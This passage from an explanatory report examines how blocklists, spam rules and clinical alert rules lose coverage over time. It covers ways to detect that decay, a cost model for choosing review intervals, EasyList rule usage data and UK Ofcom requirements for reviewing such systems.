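New terms are also useful for testing coverage. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) describes a pilot test with 50 Chinese sentences that used new expressions to convey toxic meanings indirectly. Widely used moderation services, including Perspective API and one from the Chinese company Baidu, detected fewer than 20% of them. The researchers chose sentences with hidden meanings, so the services could detect a much larger share of ordinary abuse. The researchers then collected 974 such expressions through a process that included human review, and recorded the usual and new meanings of each.

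### Running two versions on the same messages

A maintainer who has updated a list can keep running the old version silently next to the new one, much as Guerra and colleagues compared six releases of SpamAssassin. Both versions receive the same messages, so the number of messages and the share that are harmful cancel out of the formula:

old hits / new hits = old coverage / new coverage

Suppose 1,500 messages are harmful, and the old version catches 900 while the new one catches 1,200. The ratio of old catches to new catches is 75%. If the number of harmful messages doubles and each version still catches the same share, they catch 1,800 and 2,400, and the ratio is still 75%. If the ratio falls while both versions stay fixed, the old version is losing coverage relative to the new one. The ratio doesn't show a loss that reduces both versions' coverage by the same proportion.

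A higher count for the new version could also come from false positives, so a reviewer needs to check the messages that only one version matched. Suppose both versions catch the same 850 harmful messages. Then the new version alone catches another 350, and the old one alone catches another 50. The reviewer can check those 400, plus any harmless messages that only one version matched, without searching through a million. The 50 that only the old version catches may have matched an entry that the maintainer should restore.

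The comparison can't reveal the other 250 harmful messages, which both versions miss. The overlap calculation would underestimate their number because the two lists share most of their entries. It gives a total of 900 × 1,200 / 850, or about 1,270 harmful messages, when the true total is 1,500.

### Finding the rules that depend on a code

When someone plans to change a code, staff can look for the affected rules before any fail. This requires an index that lists every rule that uses a given drug, test or department code. Before the Boston hospital changed amiodarone's code, a search for the old code would have returned the thyroid alert.

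The Oregon hospital had a system that warned staff when a change in one part of the record software might affect another, but people had to maintain the connections by hand. Many details, such as department entries, were written separately into several parts of the software. The hospital often created and closed these entries, mainly for billing and scheduling, and one closure disabled the height alert without any visible change in the clinic. Kassakian and colleagues thought it impractical to retest every rule after every change. An index would let staff find the rules that used the changed code and run probes on only those rules before the change took effect.

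An index of individual codes would still miss some connections. In the case Wright and colleagues described, varenicline nasal spray joined a list automatically, without any change to an existing code. The index would also have to show which lists a new product would join. In the enoxaparin case, the placeholder entry still existed, but most doctors no longer found it when they searched for the drug. An index would have helped only if it also covered changes to the search menu.

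Tracing these connections is only one part of maintaining the rules. In *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (2018), Wright, Ash and colleagues report that a panel of 28 experts reduced 72 suggested practices to 47, in categories that included design, testing, monitoring and governance. They acknowledge that not every organisation has the money and staff for all 47, and that the most robust methods require a data warehouse, a central store of records for analysis. The panel rated how important and feasible each practice was, but those ratings don't show how many faults it would prevent.

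Tracing can't detect new slang or evasion, because nobody registers those changes in advance. The table shows which causes of decay each method detects best.

| Method | Causes it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart | Sudden changes in codes or in the system that feeds the rule | Slow declines, and losses offset by a rise in harmful cases |
| Probes | New codes and changes in the system that feeds the rule | New words and situations nobody thought to test |
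| Random review | Evasion, new words, changed meanings and a changed mix of cases | Rare misses, and words the reviewer doesn't understand |
| Second source | Evasion, new words and a changed mix of cases | Cases that both sources miss |
| Search for new words | New words and some altered spellings | New meanings, rare words and codes outside the text it searches |
| Old and new versions together | Evasion, new words and a changed mix of cases, if the new version covers them | Cases that both versions miss |
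| Dependency tracing | Planned changes to codes and connected systems | Evasion, changes in language and unrecorded connections |

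## How often to review a list, and what upkeep costs

How often a maintainer should review a list depends on how quickly it loses coverage, what a review costs and how much harm a miss does. All three differ widely between the cases.

| Case | What changed | Was anyone evading the rule? | How fast coverage fell | How people found the fault | How often anyone reviewed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
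| SpamAssassin's content rules | Spammers' techniques | Partly | Most new rules matched less spam after their first year | Tests on sorted mail | With each release at first, now nightly |
| SpamAssassin's date rule | The year became 2010 | No | No fall, but false positives jumped overnight | One person noticed 14 months early, but the fix didn't reach users | Nightly, on a version that already had the fix |
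| Instagram's hashtag ban | Spellings | Mostly yes | Not measured | Studies and press investigations | No published schedule |
| Coded words in videos | Vocabulary and spelling | Yes, often to protect lawful videos | Unknown on TikTok; creators altered 2.7% of the words counted in Chinese captions | Interviews and caption analysis | No published schedule |
| Hate-word lists | New slurs and new meanings | Sometimes | No reliable measurement | Tests on later posts | Varied; Hatebase's operators retired it in 2022 |
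| Amiodarone alert | The drug's internal code | No | No fall for a year, then a gradual one | By chance, in a demonstration | No regular review reported |
| EuroSCORE | Safer surgery and older patients | No | Actual deaths fell from 76% to 37% of the predicted number in ten years | Comparison with actual deaths | New version after 13 years |
| Clinical guidelines | New research | No | Half out of date after 5.8 years, by one estimate | Expert survey and literature search | Varied; researchers proposed every three years |
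| Claude 4's safety training | Developers began to use the models as agents | No | Not measured | Fictional test scenarios | No schedule reported |

SpamAssassin's nightly tests are the only frequent check in the table that routinely finds decayed rules. People found most of the other faults by chance or through a special study. This doesn't show that regular reviews fail, because researchers have little to write about when a review catches a fault early.

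### An illustration with invented numbers

None of the cases provides a reliable rate of decay for a blocklist, so this model uses an invented one. A list catches 90% of harmful messages just after each review, and its coverage then halves every 12 months. After *t* months, its coverage is *c*e^(−*λt*), where *c* is the starting coverage of 0.9 and *λ* is the decay rate, ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 per month. If reviews are *T* months apart, the average is:

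average coverage = *c*(1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*)

| Time between reviews | Average coverage | Coverage just before a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 87% | 85% |
| 3 months | 83% | 76% |
| 6 months | 76% | 64% |
| 12 months | 65% | 45% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews takes three more reviews a year and raises average coverage by about 18 percentage points. Moving from quarterly to monthly takes another eight and adds only about five points.

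### The interval that costs least

Let *K* be the cost of one review, and *L* the monthly cost of harm if the list caught nothing. *L* is the number of harmful messages per month multiplied by the cost of missing one. Reviews cost *K*/*T* per month. In the first months after a review, coverage falls by about *cλ* per month, so the average loss over a short interval is *cλT*/2. The total monthly cost of reviews and decay is therefore about:

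*K*/*T* + *LcλT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*K* / (*Lcλ*))

If a review costs $500, and a platform receives 1,000 harmful messages a month and puts the cost of each miss at $2, then *L* is $2,000 and the best interval is about three months. Because of the square root, quadrupling the harm per miss would only halve the best interval.

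The formula is accurate only for short intervals. Over longer ones it overstates the loss, because exponential decline slows as coverage shrinks. When the formula gives 12 months, the exact answer under the same assumptions is about 16 months.

A maintainer can estimate *λ* by measuring coverage twice. In the previous section's example, the blocklist's coverage fell from 90% to 60% in six months, so *λ* is ln(0.9/0.6) / 6, or 0.068 per month, and coverage halves about every ten months. Such estimates are rough, but a moderate error adds little to the total cost. Under the formula, reviewing at twice or half the optimal rate raises that cost by only 25%.

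The cost of a review includes finding out what the list misses. In that example, estimating this accurately took a random sample of about 42,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, a reviewer would need about 117 hours, which costs $3,500 at $30 an hour. At that cost, the formula's interval between reviews grows from three months to about eight. It therefore makes sense to run cheap checks, such as probes and comparisons with user reports, much more often than a full sample.

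The model also assumes that each review restores coverage to 90%. A reviewer who doesn't know the new slang will restore less, however often they review the list. The model leaves out false positives, which would justify reviewing a list full of ambiguous words more often.

### Reviews after a change

The formula doesn't account for code changes, which can remove all of a rule's coverage in a day. If such a change comes at a random point between quarterly reviews, the rule stays broken for about six and a half weeks on average. A rule that normally catches 30 cases a day would miss nearly 1,400 cases in that time. Monthly reviews would reduce that to about 460, and a test on the day of the change could prevent almost all of the misses.

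A scheduled review of how often alerts fire could also have missed the amiodarone fault in its first year, when the alert still fired normally, so the best time to look for affected rules was the day the code changed.

Several of the earlier failures followed events that could have prompted a check:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| A drug, test or department code changes | Every rule that uses the code, with a newly entered test case |
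| A listed drug comes out in a new form | Whether the new form belongs on the list |
| Someone upgrades the software or an outside service | Probes for all the rules that depend on it |
| A major news event starts new discussions | A sample of recent messages, for new terms |
| Complaints or dismissals rise sharply | A sample of the rule's matches |
| A new year or flu season approaches | The rule's response to a test case with a future date |

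Scheduled reviews are still necessary, because people who coin a slur don't notify the maintainers of blocklists.

### How many of EasyList's rules do anything?

Reviews often add entries without removing old ones. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) traced nine years of changes to EasyList, a public list that ad blockers use to decide which parts of a web page to block. Contributors added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146, about 2.4 additions for every removal.

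Contributors edited the list often, with half of all edits coming within about 70 minutes of the previous one, but they mostly added rules. Half of the rules they removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. That figure excludes rules still on the list, so it probably understates how long a typical rule lasts.

The researchers visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018 to find out which EasyList rules did anything. Half were the 5,000 most popular sites, and the rest were chosen at random from the remainder of the top million. On each site, an automated browser loaded the home page and up to three linked pages, and recorded every request for an image, script or other file. The researchers blocked nothing during the visits, and later compared the recorded requests with EasyList's blocking and exception rules, leaving out the rules that only hide parts of a page.

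| Matches in 74 days | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| None | 90.16% |
| 1 to 100 | 4.45% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3.56% |
| More than 1,000 | 1.83% |

Many of the unused rules that Snyder and colleagues call "dead weight" in common browsing may still work. A rule written for one small website can match only if the browser visits that site, and the sample included about 0.5% of the sites outside the top 5,000. The browser also ran on servers in the eastern United States and didn't log in to any site, so it could have missed advertisements shown only in other countries or only to members.

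New rules weren't much more likely to match than older ones. Of the 2,202 rules that contributors added during the study, 9.45% matched at least once. Those that did averaged 0.65 uses a day, compared with 6.14 for older rules. One rule from 2010, for web addresses containing "/ads/", matched 748,330 times. Deleting the oldest rules would have removed some of the most useful ones.

Some rules on a blocklist become useless because websites evade them. One website moved an advertisement from a folder called "ad" to one called "gen", and the rule that had blocked it no longer matched. Snyder and colleagues did not find that advertisers in general reacted this way.

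Unused rules made a list slower to prepare. An iPhone X took 0.24 seconds with 1,000 rules and 7.4 seconds with 40,000. Apple's phones also accepted at most 50,000 rules at the time, so EasyList left little room for the extra lists that people who browse in other languages often need.

A word-list entry that no longer catches anything harmful still takes computing time to check, and it can block innocent messages, especially if the word has gained another meaning.

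### Retiring a rule when its target might return

A long period without matches is weak evidence that a rule has become useless. If the harmful cases a rule targets occur at random, once every two years on average, a given year has a 61% chance of passing without one. A hospital wouldn't want to delete a warning about a rare but fatal drug interaction because it hadn't been triggered for a year.

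A broken rule can also look obsolete. The amiodarone alert fired less and less while patients still needed thyroid tests, and a hospital that removed alerts that rarely fired might have deleted it. Before removing such a rule, a maintainer should run a probe to check whether it can still match. If it can, the maintainer should then check whether another rule catches the same cases.

A correct decision to retire a rule can become wrong later. For example, one old type of spam began to return just as SpamAssassin's 2009 release stopped catching it. As a precaution, the maintainer can let a retired rule keep recording its matches without blocking anything, then turn blocking back on if the matches return.

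Snyder and colleagues designed a way for ad blockers to update their set of commonly used rules automatically. The software checks each request against the common rules before sending it, then checks the remaining rules in the background. If one of those matches, the software adds it to the common rules, so the unwanted content usually loads only once. This was 62.5% faster than a popular ad blocker and kept more than 99% of its coverage. But they tested it on the same websites they had used to choose the common rules, so coverage could be lower elsewhere. The method suits ad blocking, where a single miss does little harm, but would be a poor choice for drug warnings.

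### Expiry dates and named owners

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether a rule is still needed. If SpamAssassin's date rule had expired at the end of 2009, it would not have added spam points to ordinary mail the next day. Expiry dates also suit temporary entries, such as a name that a court has ordered a company to suppress.

The right action on that date depends on which error is worse. A rule that mainly risks false positives can expire automatically. If a miss could injure someone, the rule should stay on while the system reminds its owner to review it. Otherwise it could fail as the flu-vaccine reminder did when the person who turned it on each year was on leave.

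The flu reminder also shows why an owner needs a deputy. Large public projects need deputies too, because a few people may do most of the work. More than 6,000 people had registered on EasyList's forum, but five contributors made 77% of the changes to the list.

An owner can also make sure that a correction covers more than the original complaint. Techdirt's *Facebook Struggles To Correctly Moderate The Word 'Hoe'* describes how Facebook removed posts in January 2021 that mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon. Its software had apparently mistaken the name for an insult. Facebook apologised and said it was correcting the error. Later that year, it told a member of a gardening group that the comment "Push pull hoe!" broke its rules on bullying. Facebook added human moderators to check automated decisions about such terms only after this second case. An owner could have looked up the word's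 other meanings after the first complaint.

### What UK rules say about review

In its draft code under the Online Safety Act, in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2023), the UK's communications regulator Ofcom proposed that large services with a medium or high risk of fraud scan public posts for keywords linked to items used in fraud. They would have reviewed the keyword list at least every six months, or sooner if there was evidence of many misses or false positives.

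The draft asked services to test keywords on a sample of posts before using them and to keep a written record of every review. Moderators would also have checked a sample of flagged posts for false positives, but not a sample of the posts that the list let through. To find misses, services would have relied on moderators' other decisions and on reports from users and experts, so a code word that nobody reported could have gone unnoticed.

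Ofcom dropped the keyword measure in December 2024. According to its *Summary of each chapter*, Ofcom decided after feedback to work on a broader and more flexible measure for automated moderation. The keyword measure is absent from Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June that includes amendments that were not yet in force. The codes therefore set no interval for reviewing keyword lists.

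The June text does include other reviews:

| Subject | When to review |
|---|---|
| Software that matches known images of child sexual abuse | At least every six months |
| Software that matches known intimate images shared without consent | At least every six months |
| Lists of web addresses with child sexual abuse material | "Regularly" |
| A large service's management of illegal harm | Every year |
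| A service's plan for a public-safety crisis | When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that is earlier |

A service that follows these recommendations counts as complying with the related legal duties, but it may use other methods if it records how they meet those duties. Ofcom expected the intimate-image measure to come into force in autumn 2026.

The six-month reviews examine the balance between misses and false positives in the matching software, but the lists it uses need more frequent updates. In a response quoted in Ofcom's *Service Design and User Choice*, the WeProtect Global Alliance said that the Internet Watch Foundation updates and reviews its list of web addresses with abuse material twice a day. The Association of British Insurers warned that even an up-to-date list doesn't stop people from creating new, similar addresses.

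The June text also recommends that every service name a person accountable for its legal duties on illegal content. Large services, and those with several kinds of risk, should track new types of illegal content and unusual increases in existing ones, then update their policies in response. This is a form of event-triggered review, though it applies to policies in general and doesn't mention word lists.

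On 16 November 2026, Ofcom announced more measures, mainly on child sexual abuse and terrorism. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) says the regulator will consult next spring on technology to detect a broader range of harms.

Separate telecoms rules will make some blocklists compulsory. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) requires mobile operators to block texts containing web links or phone numbers that they reasonably believe scammers have used. The rules apply to messages between individuals from 18 January 2027 and to business messages from 15 July 2027. Operators must "regularly review" their systems, but the rules set no fixed interval. Operators must also keep records of those reviews for at least five years, under the supervision of a senior person.

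Operators must also monitor false positives and correct their causes. Ofcom expects few errors from links and numbers that operators have confirmed as scams. Operators told Ofcom that mistakes were more likely to come from unchecked links that looked suspicious, or from human error in choosing keywords.
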